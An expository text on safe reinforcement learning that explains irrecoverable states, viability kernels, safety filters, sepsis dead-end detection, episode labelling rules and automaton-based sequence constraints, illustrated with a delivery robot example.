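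Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* that choosing, at every step, an action that does not lead directly to an unsafe state is not enough to stay safe, because eventually there may be no such action. The car that is too close to the pedestrian can follow this rule until just before the collision, when every available action leads directly to it.

An agent therefore has to look several steps ahead. Tan and colleagues call a state k-irrecoverable if a violation is certain within k steps, and they assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps. Thomas and colleagues make the same assumption and use this number to work out how large the penalty for violations has to be. For the car, the limit is its stopping time, which in the example is 2.5 seconds on a dry road and 10 seconds on ice, or 25 and 100 steps if a step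 takes a tenth of a second.

When the agent has to learn the dynamics from experience, its predictions get less accurate the further ahead it looks, because it feeds each prediction into the next one and errors accumulate. Thomas and colleagues tested horizons of 5 and 10 steps on four simulated walking and running robots, and found that 10 worked slightly better. Such short horizons suit robots that fall over quickly, but they would miss a slow process such as organ failure in a patient.

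### Critical states, supercritical states and the viability kernel

Researchers use several names for irrecoverable states. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning*, distinguish critical from supercritical states. In a critical state, the system is in danger, but a backup policy can still return it to a safe state. In a supercritical state, no policy can guarantee that the system avoids damage. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the state is critical, because the car has to brake almost immediately. At 15 metres, the state is supercritical. Hans and colleagues tested their approach on a simplified gas turbine simulation.

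Massiani and colleagues use viability theory, a branch of mathematics that studies whether a system can stay within given limits. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure for ever:

viability kernel = {s : some policy starting from s never enters the failure set}

The viability kernel is the largest set of states in which a system can be kept safe. The system can stay in this set indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within a finite time. Every state outside the kernel is therefore either already a failure or irrecoverable, and Massiani and colleagues call the set of these states the unviability kernel.

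The definition requires only that some policy keeps the system safe, so a state in the viability kernel can still be one wrong action away from a violation. An agent that has not learned which actions are safe can violate the constraint every time from a state that is recoverable in principle.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

If the number of states is finite and the possible results of each action are known, a computer can find these states by working backwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* gives a procedure of this kind for episodes of fixed length. Without a time limit, it works as follows:

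1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. For each state outside the set, check the possible results of every action. Add the state if every action may lead into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until it adds no more states.

In symbols, one pass turns the current set U into

U ∪ {s : for every action a, there is a state s′ in U with P(s′ | s, a) > 0}

The paper calls the states in the resulting set "potentially unsafe". The procedure always finishes, because each pass either adds at least one state or is the last.

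For the delivery robot, the set starts with the crash and the restricted room. The first pass adds the slide, because braking and steering both lead to the crash. It does not add the ramp, which can lead to the goal or the slide, because neither was in the set when the pass began. The second pass adds the ramp, because the slide is now in the set and every action on the ramp can lead to it. The third pass adds nothing. The start stays outside the set because the robot can take the detour or wait. The goal and the flat battery stay outside because each leads only back to itself.

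An action is safe if none of its possible next states is in the final set. In the robot's start state, the safe actions are taking the detour and waiting. The paper proves that a policy with no chance of a violation exists exactly when the start state is outside the final set. If the designer removed both safe actions, the next pass would add the start state to the set, and no training could produce a policy that is certain to be safe.

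If episodes have a time limit, the set of potentially unsafe states depends on how many steps remain. At the last step, the set contains only the unsafe states themselves, and each additional remaining step allows one more backward pass. A robot that enters the slide on the last step is therefore not in a potentially unsafe state, because the crash would come after the episode ended. The hopping robot that threw itself forward just before the time limit exploited this too. If the danger continues after the episode ends, the designer should run the procedure without a time limit.

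The calculation becomes much harder when states consist of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, which have to be divided into a grid. With 50 values for each quantity, six quantities give about 16 billion grid cells. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit of this kind of calculation at six continuous dimensions, while the paper's own test environment provides more than 40.

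### States where a violation is only possible

The backward procedure marks both the slide and the ramp, although a robot on the ramp reaches the goal nine times out of ten. It marks the ramp because step 2 adds a state when every action *may* lead into the set. If step 2 instead adds a state only when every action *must* lead into the set, the procedure marks the slide but not the ramp. The two versions mark the same states when every action has only one possible result.

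The two definitions can be compared using the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from each state. For the robot, this probability is 0 at the start, 0.1 on the ramp and 1 in the slide. In a finite environment, the "may" version marks every state where this probability is above 0. A state is irrecoverable in the strict sense if the probability equals 1.

A simple "must" version of the procedure can miss irrecoverable states. Fatemi and colleagues test their method in Life-Gate, a small grid world with a region from which the agent will inevitably reach a "death gate" after a random number of steps. Suppose each step takes the agent into the gate with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in place. The chance that it is still alive after ten steps is about 6 in a million, and keeps falling towards zero. But every action might leave the agent in place, in a state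 that is not yet in the set, so the procedure never adds that state.

Fatemi and colleagues use a value function to identify dead ends. They give the agent a reward of −1 when it reaches a bad ending and 0 at every other step, without discounting. The highest expected return from a state is therefore the negative of the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending. A state is a dead end exactly when this value is −1, however long the ending takes to arrive.

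The "may" version, by contrast, can mark far too many states. Suppose that every action of the delivery robot, including waiting, carries a one-in-a-billion chance that a falling shelf will knock the robot into someone. The procedure then marks the start as well as the ramp and the slide, and no longer distinguishes the detour from the ramp. For a car in traffic, it could mark every state on the road, because another driver could always do something unexpected.

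Some researchers therefore use a probability threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) defines an unsafe region as the set of state–action pairs whose probability of leading to an unsafe state exceeds a threshold η between 0 and 1. During training, an episode stops when the agent enters this region, before any violation occurs.

| Term | Used by | Condition | Ramp | Slide |
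|---|---|---|---|---|
| irrecoverable | Thomas and colleagues, Tan and colleagues | every sequence of actions leads to a violation | not defined for random results | yes |
| dead end | Fatemi and colleagues | a bad ending is certain whatever the agent does | no | yes |
| supercritical | Hans and colleagues | no policy can guarantee that damage is avoided | yes | yes |
| potentially unsafe | *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* | every action may lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state | yes | yes |
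| in an unsafe region | Zhang and Guo | the probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds η | only if η is below 0.1 | yes |

Choosing η involves a trade-off. A high threshold lets the agent explore for longer, but it also allows more violations. To estimate how much longer, Zhang and Guo assume that the risk increases in a straight line from p₀ at the start of an unsafe episode to 1 at the violation. If the violation comes at step H, the agent enters the unsafe region after about

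H · (η − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

steps. With H = 100 and p₀ = 0.1, a threshold of 0.55 stops the episode after 50 steps, and a threshold of 0.82 after 80. The straight line is a rough assumption, however. The robot's risk jumps from 0.1 to 1 as it enters the slide, and no threshold between those two values would stop it any earlier.

Zhang and Guo's probability also differs from the lowest achievable risk because it depends on how the agent behaves. They train a classifier on the agent's own trajectories, including those that ended in an unsafe state. In their model each action has one possible result, so whether a state–action pair leads to a violation depends on what the agent does afterwards. A state can therefore look dangerous because the driver is clumsy, even if a better driver could recover from it. The probability is useful for warning that driver, but it does not show that the state is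 irrecoverable.

### Learning which states are irrecoverable

When the dynamics are unknown, an agent has to estimate these sets from experience. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* includes an algorithm that treats every action as safe at first, because it has no recorded results, so the agent has to run into some of the dangers to learn about them. After each episode, the algorithm records the transitions the agent saw and repeats the backward calculation. The paper proves that, with high probability, the total violation grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps produce about twice as much violation.

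Recorded data can also make states look irrecoverable when they aren't. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) softens the definition of a supercritical state to one from which no *known* policy avoids a catastrophic failure. It estimates these states from a training log. It turns the log into a graph by grouping similar states into nodes and connecting the nodes between which the agent moved. If the criterion for similarity is too strict, no two runs share a node. Every state in a failed run then looks supercritical, because the graph has no path from it that avoids the failure, and every state in a successful run looks safe.

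Tan and colleagues use a value function instead. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step without a violation, and the episode ends at the first violation. From a safe state, the best possible return is 1/(1 − γ). If a violation is unavoidable and the agent can delay it by at most k steps, the best return is

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, a safe state has a value of 100, while a state from which the agent can avoid a violation for only 10 steps has a value of about 9.6. A threshold between these values separates the safe states from the irrecoverable ones. Tan and colleagues use a threshold of 50, which is the value of a state about 69 steps from a violation.

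This works in theory if the learned values are close to the true ones, but even a well-trained agent's values may not be. Tan and colleagues trained an ordinary network on Cart-Pole that kept the pole up for 493 out of 500 steps on average. They then tested whether a threshold on its values could separate safe states from unsafe ones. This requires every unsafe state to have a value below the threshold, and every state above the threshold to have some action that keeps the agent above it. The network met these conditions in only about 48 percent of the states. A good agent rarely comes close to failing, so it gathers little experience of the states near the boundary. Limiting the range of the network's values, training it directly on unsafe states and starting episodes from more varied states each improved the results in some respect.

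### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues looked for irrecoverable states in the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which treatment can make the patient worse. They define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die with probability 1, whatever treatment follows. A rescue state is one from which some course of treatment leads to recovery with probability 1. Many patients are in neither kind of state.

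The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients, and covered 19,611 people, 1,881 of whom died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measured variables. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained on 75 percent of the patients and reported results on a separate 20 percent, of whom 2,660 survived and 282 died.

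They trained two networks. One used the −1 reward described above to estimate the lowest achievable probability of death after each treatment. The other received a reward of +1 for recovery and estimated the highest achievable probability of recovery. The aim is only to identify treatments to avoid, because finding the best treatment would be unreliable when nobody can test new treatments on patients to gather more data. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end with a probability of at least 80 percent, for example, a policy should choose it no more than 20 percent of the time.

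On its own, this rule would still allow the delivery robot to take the ramp in up to 90 percent of its episodes, because the ramp leads to a crash only 10 percent of the time.

The researchers raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death exceeded 25 percent and the estimated chance of recovery was below 75 percent. They raised a yellow flag at looser thresholds of 15 and 85 percent. They assessed a patient's state by the median value across the 25 treatments, because sparse data could make the estimated value of the apparently best treatment wrong.

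At 48 hours before death, 2.7 percent of the patients who died had a red flag, compared with 0.2 percent of survivors at the corresponding time. At 24 hours, the networks flagged more than 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours were a stronger sign, occurring in 32.6 percent of the patients who died and 0.5 percent of the survivors.

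In a smaller group of 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, the researchers compared the hours around the first flag of either colour. Survivors and patients who died had looked similar before the flag but diverged after it. The estimated values began to worsen 4 to 8 hours before the flag, so an earlier warning might be possible. By the networks' estimates, better treatments than the ones given had been available at that point, for survivors as well.

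Because far more patients survived than died, even low false positive rates can make a large share of the flags wrong. If every test patient had a long enough record, flagging 12 percent of the 282 who died would give about 34 correct flags, and flagging 0.6 percent of the 2,660 who survived would give about 16 false ones. Roughly a third of the flagged patients would then have survived. The flags also missed most of the patients who died.

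The study does not show that any particular patient was in a dead end. A red flag starts at an estimated 25 percent risk of death, whereas the definition of a dead end requires 100 percent. The median treatment is also the wrong test, because in a dead end even the best treatment must fail. "Regardless of all future treatment" can only refer to the 25 dose combinations in the model, so an operation or a different drug might save a patient for whom all of these would fail.

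Another difficulty is that Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last record before an expected death, which includes cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. The networks may therefore partly predict when people will stop treatment, and a state can look like a dead end because people believed it was one and stopped treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks probably extrapolate beyond the treatments in the data. They also acknowledge that they did not test the networks on another hospital's records, have clinicians review the advice on which treatments to avoid, or check whether the results differed between demographic groups. They warn against reading a red flag as a mathematical dead end or using it alone to deny a patient treatment. I think they're right, because the flags identify patients at high risk, some of whom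 may be past saving.

### Filters that avoid failure with certainty

If the irrecoverable states are known, a separate program called a safety filter can keep the agent out of them. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if necessary. Oh and colleagues proved in 2026 that a perfect filter does not prevent the agent from learning the best safe policy.

If the probability of ever entering a failure state must be exactly 0, the agent has to stay in the largest set of states in which it can always choose an action whose possible results all remain in the set. This set is the "may" version of the viability kernel, in which one possible bad result is enough to rule out an action. For the delivery robot, the set consists of the start, the detour, the goal and the flat battery. A perfect filter replaces an action only if that action could take the agent out of the set.

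The theorem has three parts. First, every training run stays in the safe set, whatever actions the agent proposes. Second, an algorithm that learns successfully in ordinary environments of the same general type also learns successfully with the filter in place. Third, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never risks a failure.

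The delivery robot shows why this works. Suppose the filter replaces both the ramp and the restricted room with waiting. The robot then earns 0 for proposing the ramp and 6 for proposing the detour, which the filter allows, so it learns to propose the detour. If the filter instead replaces the ramp with the detour, the robot earns 6 whichever of the two it proposes. Neither version of the filter blocks the best safe policy, so the agent can always find it. An overcautious filter that also blocked the detour would leave the robot with a return of 0.

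Safety can still reduce reward under the theorem. The robot could earn an expected 9 on the ramp and 9.5 through the restricted room, but the filter limits it to 6. The loss comes from the safety requirements rather than the filter, since any other method that met them with certainty would also earn at most 6.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars. In the other, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the surrounding walls. They could not compute a perfect filter, so they used two approximations. The first filter used a learned estimate of which states were safe. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than with either comparison method, neither of which used a filter. The second filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre,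 and allowed the action only if the car could stop without a failure. With this filter, there were no violations in five training runs on each task. With both filters, the agents earned at least as much reward as those trained by the comparison methods.

The absence of violations depends partly on the pillars and walls not moving, which keeps a car safe once it has stopped. A car that stops on a motorway may still be hit. A real car would also need an accurate model of its own movements to simulate the emergency manoeuvre.

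The theorem also assumes that a safe set exists and that training starts inside it. If every action in the model has even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. Oh and colleagues are considering systems whose disturbances stay within known limits, and they refer to the engineering practice of specifying the conditions under which a system must never fail. A filter for a car might allow for rain and worn tyres but not for an earthquake. The probability of failure is then exactly 0 only under the conditions the engineers included.

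## What makes an episode unsafe

Even a complete list of unsafe states does not settle which of the delivery robot's episodes are unsafe. A robot that drives through the restricted room visits an unsafe state but ends at the goal, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that episode was safe. To count unsafe episodes, they have to choose a labelling rule. There are four common kinds:

- Under an end-state rule, an episode is unsafe if its end state is unsafe.
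- Under an any-visit rule, an episode is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state anywhere.
- Under a budget rule, an episode is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a fixed budget.
- Under a sequence rule, an episode is unsafe if the order or duration of its states breaks a requirement, even if each state is harmless on its own.

### The last state or every state

Zolfagharian and colleagues count an episode as unsafe if it visits any unsafe state. Checking only the final state would give the same labels under Geibel and Wysotzki's definitions, where every error state ends the episode, but not for the delivery robot, which can enter an unsafe state and leave it before the episode ends.

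| Choice in the start state | Probability of an unsafe episode, end-state rule | Probability of an unsafe episode, any-visit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Restricted room | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Only the figure for the restricted room changes, from certainly safe to certainly unsafe. If the robot must never produce an unsafe episode, its best choice under the end-state rule is the restricted room, with a return of 9.5. The any-visit rule excludes that room, so the best choice becomes the detour, with a return of 6.

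An end-state rule is appropriate when the requirement concerns only the state in which the agent finishes. For example, a robot must not finish its shift parked in front of a fire exit, but it may drive past the exit any number of times. For most other requirements, such as not hitting people, an episode that includes a violation is unsafe even if it ends in a safe state.

The two rules also differ in when the label is final. Once the robot enters the restricted room, the episode is permanently unsafe under the any-visit rule, so an operator watching the robot can react immediately. Under the end-state rule, the episode can still receive either label until it ends.

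### A budget for the whole episode

A budget rule adds up a cost c over the states of the episode and compares the total with a budget d. The episode is unsafe if

c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_T) > d

where s_T is the end state. If every unsafe state costs 1, every other state costs 0 and the budget is 0, this is the any-visit rule again. Other numbers allow some violations and not others. Suppose the delivery robot pays 1 for the restricted room and 10 for a crash. With a budget of 0, an episode with either violation is unsafe. With a budget of 1, the room becomes acceptable and only the crash makes an episode unsafe. With a budget of 10, no episode is unsafe.

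Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, consider choosing these costs a major difficulty of the approach. They argue that designing costs is no easier than designing rewards, especially when people are unsure which patterns of behaviour are safe. The standard constrained MDP also limits the average total cost over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed the budget without breaking the constraint.

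An episode's total cost also does not depend on the order in which its costs occur. One of Low and Kumar's test tasks is an air-conditioning system that must not let a server room stay above a certain temperature for two or more consecutive steps. Suppose the room is too hot at steps 3 and 4 of one episode, and at steps 3 and 9 of another. If each hot step costs 1, both episodes have a total cost of 2, so any budget that allows one also allows the other, even though only the first breaks the requirement.

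### Why some requirements need the history

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed must not exceed a limit within a set period. Suppose the limit is 11 metres per second, averaged over any three consecutive steps. A car that drives at 12, 6, 12, 6 and 12 metres per second has averages of 10, 8 and 10, so it complies. One that drives at 6, 12, 12, 12 and 6 breaks the limit, because it averages 12 over the middle three steps. Both cars drive at 12 three times and at 6 twice, so a list of forbidden speeds or a cost for each speed would have to treat them alike.

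Prashant and Easwaran therefore label trajectories, and parts of trajectories, as safe or unsafe, and use these labels to estimate the states from which the current policy is likely to break the rule. If the state contains only the car's present speed, the estimate has to average over different histories, because a speed of 12 is harmless after a slow step but breaks the rule after two fast ones.

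Many of these requirements are *safety properties*, a term from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how systems behave. A requirement is a safety property if every trajectory that violates it begins with a bad prefix, a finite stretch that already shows the violation and that no continuation can repair (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026, *RECREG*). The car that drove at 6, 12, 12 and 12 has produced a bad prefix after four steps, however slowly it drives afterwards.

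Under this definition, a safety property need not involve harm. For example, "never play the same song twice in a row" is a safety property. "The robot must eventually return to its charger" is not, because the robot could still return however long it has been away, so no finite record can prove a violation. Adding a deadline, such as returning within an hour, makes it a safety property.

Compliance is harder to prove than violation. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the idea to formulas that also contain probabilities. It describes safety formulas as those whose violation can be shown in finite time but whose satisfaction cannot. If a system runs forever, the absence of violations so far doesn't prove that none will occur later.

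### An automaton for the hospital ward

A computer can check many sequence rules with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a sequence one item at a time and looks up its next state in a table.

Suppose the robot delivers parcels in a hospital with a corridor, a disinfection station, a ward and a goal that it can reach only through the ward. The corridor leads to both the station and the ward. The robot must not enter the ward before disinfecting. Neither the ward nor the corridor is forbidden in itself, so a set of unsafe locations can't express the requirement.

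The automaton needs three states, and it starts in "not disinfected":

| Automaton state | Robot is at the station | Robot is in the ward | Robot is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| not disinfected | disinfected | violated | not disinfected |
| disinfected | disinfected | disinfected | disinfected |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the robot visits the station first, the automaton moves to "disinfected" and the robot may enter the ward. If the robot goes from the corridor straight to the ward, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there for good, because disinfecting afterwards does not undo the entry. The sequences that take the automaton to "violated" are exactly the bad prefixes of the rule.

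Drawing up the table also shows that the wording is ambiguous. In this version, one visit to the station is enough for the rest of the episode. If the hospital wants the robot to disinfect before every entry, the automaton needs a fourth state, "in the ward after disinfecting", and must return from it to "not disinfected" when the robot goes back to the corridor.

Goodall and Belardinelli call a safety property *regular* if a finite automaton can recognise all of its bad prefixes. The safety property "never take more parcels out of a store than you have put in" is not regular, because checking it requires a count that could grow without limit. If the store holds at most 20 parcels, the count has a limit and the property becomes regular.

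### Turning the rule back into a set of unsafe states

The delivery robot's state and the automaton's state can form a pair, such as (corridor, disinfected). An MDP built on these pairs is called a *product MDP*. When the robot moves from s to s′, the automaton reads what is true in s′ and moves from q to q′. The transition probabilities are

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the automaton's next state, and 0 otherwise.

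The automaton only tracks what the robot does, so it does not change the robot's transition probabilities. The unsafe states of the product MDP are the pairs that contain "violated".

The direct route to the goal becomes (corridor, not disinfected), (ward, violated), (goal, violated). The route through the station becomes (corridor, not disinfected), (station, disinfected), (corridor, disinfected), (ward, disinfected), (goal, disinfected). The ward now appears in both a safe and an unsafe pair, so a set of unsafe states can express the rule about the robot's history.

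Goodall and Belardinelli adapt a proof from a standard textbook to show that this conversion is exact. For any policy, the probability of respecting the rule equals 1 minus the probability of ever reaching an unsafe pair. This holds because each path of the robot corresponds to exactly one path of pairs, with the same probability, and the path of pairs reaches "violated" exactly when the robot's path contains a bad prefix.

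The end-state and any-visit rules also agree in the product MDP, because the automaton never leaves "violated" and the final pair therefore shows whether the robot ever broke the rule. The flag that recorded whether the delivery robot had ever been in the restricted room was a two-state automaton of this kind.

Methods designed for sets of unsafe states, including the backward search for irrecoverable states, then also work on the pairs. If the corridor contains a conveyor belt that carries the robot into the ward and cannot be stopped, the pair (belt, not disinfected) is irrecoverable, but (belt, disinfected) is harmless. A search over locations alone could not distinguish the two cases.

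The agent also needs the automaton's state to choose its actions. A robot that knows only its location has to use the same policy in the corridor before and after disinfecting. If it always heads for the station, it never delivers anything, and if it always heads for the ward, it always breaks the rule. If it chose randomly, heading for the station 99 percent of the time, it would still break the rule in 1 percent of episodes and would visit the station an average of 99 times before entering the ward. A robot that also knows whether it has disinfected needs only one visit and never breaks the rule.

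### The price in extra states

The product MDP can have as many states as the number of environment states times the number of automaton states. In the hospital example, four places and three automaton states give up to 12 pairs, although some can never occur, such as (station, not disinfected). Requirements about duration usually need more automaton states than requirements about order, because the automaton has to count time steps.

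One of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments is a grid of 15 by 15 cells, in which the agent earns rewards by reaching coloured cells. They impose three alternative rules concerning cells marked B and M:

| Rule | Automaton states | Largest possible number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a B cell | 2 | 450 |
| After entering a B cell, stay there for one more step | 4 | 900 |
| After entering a B cell, reach an M cell and stay for two steps, all within 10 steps | 22 | 4,950 |

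The number of states multiplies further when an agent must obey several rules at once. For example, a rule with 4 automaton states and another with 22 could combine into an automaton with 88 states.

The extra states slow learning because the agent has to learn what to do in each pair. Researchers can offset part of this slowdown because they know the automaton's table in advance. After each real move on the grid, the learning algorithm can work out how the automaton would have changed from each of its other states, and learn from those cases too. Without this technique, Goodall and Belardinelli's agent learned slowly and often broke the rule.

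Under the rule with the 10-step deadline, an ordinary Q-learning agent that ignored safety earned an average return of 32.7 but broke the rule in practically every episode. An agent that had a safety filter and knew the environment's transition probabilities respected the rule in 99.7 percent of episodes and earned 26.3, about a fifth less than the Q-learning agent. A version that had to learn the risks from experience respected the rule in 97.9 percent of episodes, with a similar return.

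Rules about sequences are also easy to write down incorrectly. For the rule about staying one more step, the paper prints the formula

(¬B ∧ X B) → X B

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next step". Read literally, it requires that if the agent is outside B now and in B at the next step, then it is in B at the next step. This is true of every trajectory, so nothing could violate it. The slip is probably only in print. The paper's automaton has four states, which is what the intended rule needs: outside, just entered, stayed long enough, and violated.

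The approach extends to richer environments, though less exactly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and rescues divers, and it sees only the images on the screen. One rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton for this rule needs just over 30 states, most of them for the countdown. Goodall and Belardinelli used the automaton to mark violations in the recorded games, without building the product MDP. They trained a neural network that keeps a summary of the past to predict these violations.

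An agent trained without the rule had a violation rate of 0.0018, compared with 0.00025 for the filtered agent. The filtered agent scored slightly higher (2,700 against 2,440), but the difference is within the margin of error. The exact guarantees for the small grids do not automatically apply here, because the filter is only as accurate as the network's predictions.

### Learning the rule from labelled examples

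Some sequence rules would need a very large automaton. One of Low and Kumar's tasks requires a simulated walking robot to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. Even if speeds are rounded to ten levels, the last 49 speeds can form 10⁴⁹ different sequences. A smaller automaton may be enough, but writing it by hand would be tedious. Another of their rules forbids a vehicle from being outside a safe zone for more than three of the last 20 steps (15 percent). The automaton has to record which of the last 19 steps the vehicle spent outside. If the rule has not been violated, there are at most three such steps, which gives 1,160 possibilities. With one more state for "violated", 1,161 states are enough.

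Low and Kumar assume that nobody has written down the safety rule. They argue that people often find it easier to recognise an unsafe pattern than to define it or to demonstrate expert behaviour. Their method therefore starts with trajectories that somebody has labelled safe or unsafe. A trajectory is unsafe if any stretch of it is unsafe, so adding steps to an unsafe trajectory cannot make it safe.

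One method trains a recurrent neural network that reads the trajectory step by step and updates a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a probability that the behaviour is safe, and the probability for the whole trajectory is the product of these numbers. If each of 200 steps has a probability of 0.9995, the product is about 0.90. If one of those steps instead has a probability of 0.02, the product falls to about 0.02. One step with a low probability is therefore enough for the episode to be classed as unsafe, as under the any-visit rule. The step probabilities also make it possible to identify which step was responsible, which helps the agent learn what to avoid.

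The researchers tested this on nine simulated tasks. For each, they collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent trained without any safety rule. A script labelled the trajectories, and the network learned to classify them with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. The researchers then trained a new agent to earn reward while keeping at least 90 percent of its trajectories safe. They checked its compliance against the true rule instead of the network's predictions, using 100 test trajectories at a time and ten training runs. The agent learned to comply while giving up a reasonable amount of reward.

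Low and Kumar also trained a version whose policy saw only the current state, to find out whether the agent needs the history itself. This version did worse on two of the three walking and running robots and on a task where a car drives in circles, but it did reasonably well on most of the other tasks. They suggest that the current state often contains some information about the past, which is plausible. For example, a robot moving fast now has probably been moving fast for some time.

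These results depend on having plenty of accurate labels. The script labeled trajectories using the exact rule the network was supposed to discover, so someone had already written that rule. At five seconds per trajectory, a person would need about 550 hours to label 400,000 of them, and would make mistakes. The network's own error rate also limits how strict the target can be. An error of 1 to 3 percent matters little if the target allows 10 percent of trajectories to be unsafe, but is far too high if it allows only one in a thousand.

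### Where an episode begins and ends

Every labelling rule depends on where the episode starts and stops, and the designer usually chooses both.

At the start of an episode, the automaton returns to its initial state. If each delivery in the hospital is a separate episode, the robot begins every delivery as "not disinfected", even if it left the station a minute ago. The designer has to decide whether the automaton should reset or keep its state between episodes.

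An episode boundary can also hide violations. Suppose a vehicle may be outside its safe zone for at most three of any 20 consecutive steps. If it is outside only for the last three steps of one episode and the first three of the next, it has been outside for six steps in a row. But neither episode breaks the rule on its own, because each contains only three of those steps.

The point at which an episode ends matters even more, because harm can occur after the last step, like the hopping robot's fall. If a time limit ends the delivery robot's episode after two moves, the last state can be the slide, before any crash. The probability that the ramp produces an unsafe episode then falls from 0.1 to 0 under both the end-state and the any-visit rule, although the robot is just as likely to crash. It returns to 0.1 if the designer also counts irrecoverable states as unsafe.

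The designer can also let the episode continue after the task is done. Goodall and Belardinelli do this in a small version of Pacman, where the agent is rewarded only for collecting a piece of food. The episode ends when the agent leaves through an exit or after 100 steps, and the agent must avoid a ghost throughout. An ordinary Q-learning agent collected the food in about 99 percent of episodes but avoided the ghost in only 40 percent. If the episodes had ended when the agent collected the food, the count would have left out every later collision.

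The right length for an episode depends on how quickly harm becomes apparent. Goodall and Belardinelli, like Thomas and colleagues, assume that danger becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps. They use a limit of 4 steps in one grid world and 20 in the Pacman game.

Other harms appear only after the episode has ended. A patient may fall ill days after a robot entered the ward without disinfecting, and no delivery episode lasts that long. The disinfecting rule therefore replaces the illness with an earlier event that happens within the episode, the robot entering without disinfecting. This event is only a substitute, because a patient can still catch an infection from a robot that followed the rule.

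Longer episodes catch more delayed harm, but they also give the agent more chances to fail. If the probability of a violation is p at every step, independently of earlier steps, the probability that an episode of T steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If each step has an independent probability p = 0.001 of reaching an unsafe state, about 10 percent of 100-step episodes and 63 percent of 1,000-step episodes are unsafe. Grouping several tasks into one episode also raises the percentage. If the delivery robot always takes the ramp and each delivery is an episode, 10 percent of episodes are unsafe. If an episode is a working day with ten planned deliveries, 65 percent are unsafe, although the robot drives the same way.

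The same limit on the share of unsafe episodes is stricter per step when episodes are longer. In one of Goodall and Belardinelli's grid worlds, 5 percent of episodes may be unsafe and an episode lasts 400 steps, so dividing the limit evenly allows a risk of 0.000125 per step. In a task where the agent manages a data buffer, 4 percent of episodes may be unsafe and an episode lasts 40 steps, which allows 0.001 per step, eight times as much. They say an even division is usually too cautious. They prefer to subtract from the limit only the risk the agent takes at each step, which leaves more for the steps where it needs to take a risk.

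## From unsafe episodes to the safety of a policy

A policy can produce many different episodes, because chance affects the environment and often the policy's own choices. One way to measure its safety is to ask how often its episodes are unsafe. Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy π in a state s as the probability that an episode starting there reaches an error state:

ρ^π(s) = P(sₜ ∈ Φ for some t | s₀ = s)

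Φ is the set of error states, all of which end the episode. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless end state. In other states, it depends on the policy. If the designer counts the restricted room as an error state, the risk of each of the delivery robot's first choices equals the probability of an unsafe episode under the any-visit rule, which is 0.1 for the ramp.

### Risk as a sum of costs

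Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, such as the expected return. Geibel and Wysotzki show that the risk is also an expected sum. They add an absorbing state η, which the agent enters after every end state, and a cost signal that is separate from the reward. The agent pays 1 on the step from an error state to η, and 0 on every other step. The proof is short:

1. If an episode reaches an error state, it contains exactly one step from an error state to η, because the agent's control ends there and it never leaves η. The total cost C is 1.
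2. If an episode never reaches an error state, C is 0.
3. The expected total cost is therefore E[C] = 1 · P(C = 1) + 0 · P(C = 0) = P(C = 1), which is the risk.

The agent receives the penalty when it leaves an error state because an episode can also start in one. If the agent received the penalty on entering, an episode that started in an error state would go unpenalized, although its risk is 1.

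The proof requires that the agent incurs a cost only once per episode and that costs are not discounted. If the delivery robot spent five steps in the restricted room and incurred a cost of 1 at each, its total cost would be 5, which cannot be a probability. To get the risk, the designer has to assign a cost to the first unsafe state only. The state then needs the flag that records whether the robot has already been in the room.

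Since the risk is an expected sum, a variant of Q-learning can learn it from experience. The risk of a state that is not an end state is the average risk of the states that may follow. The risk on the ramp, for example, is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

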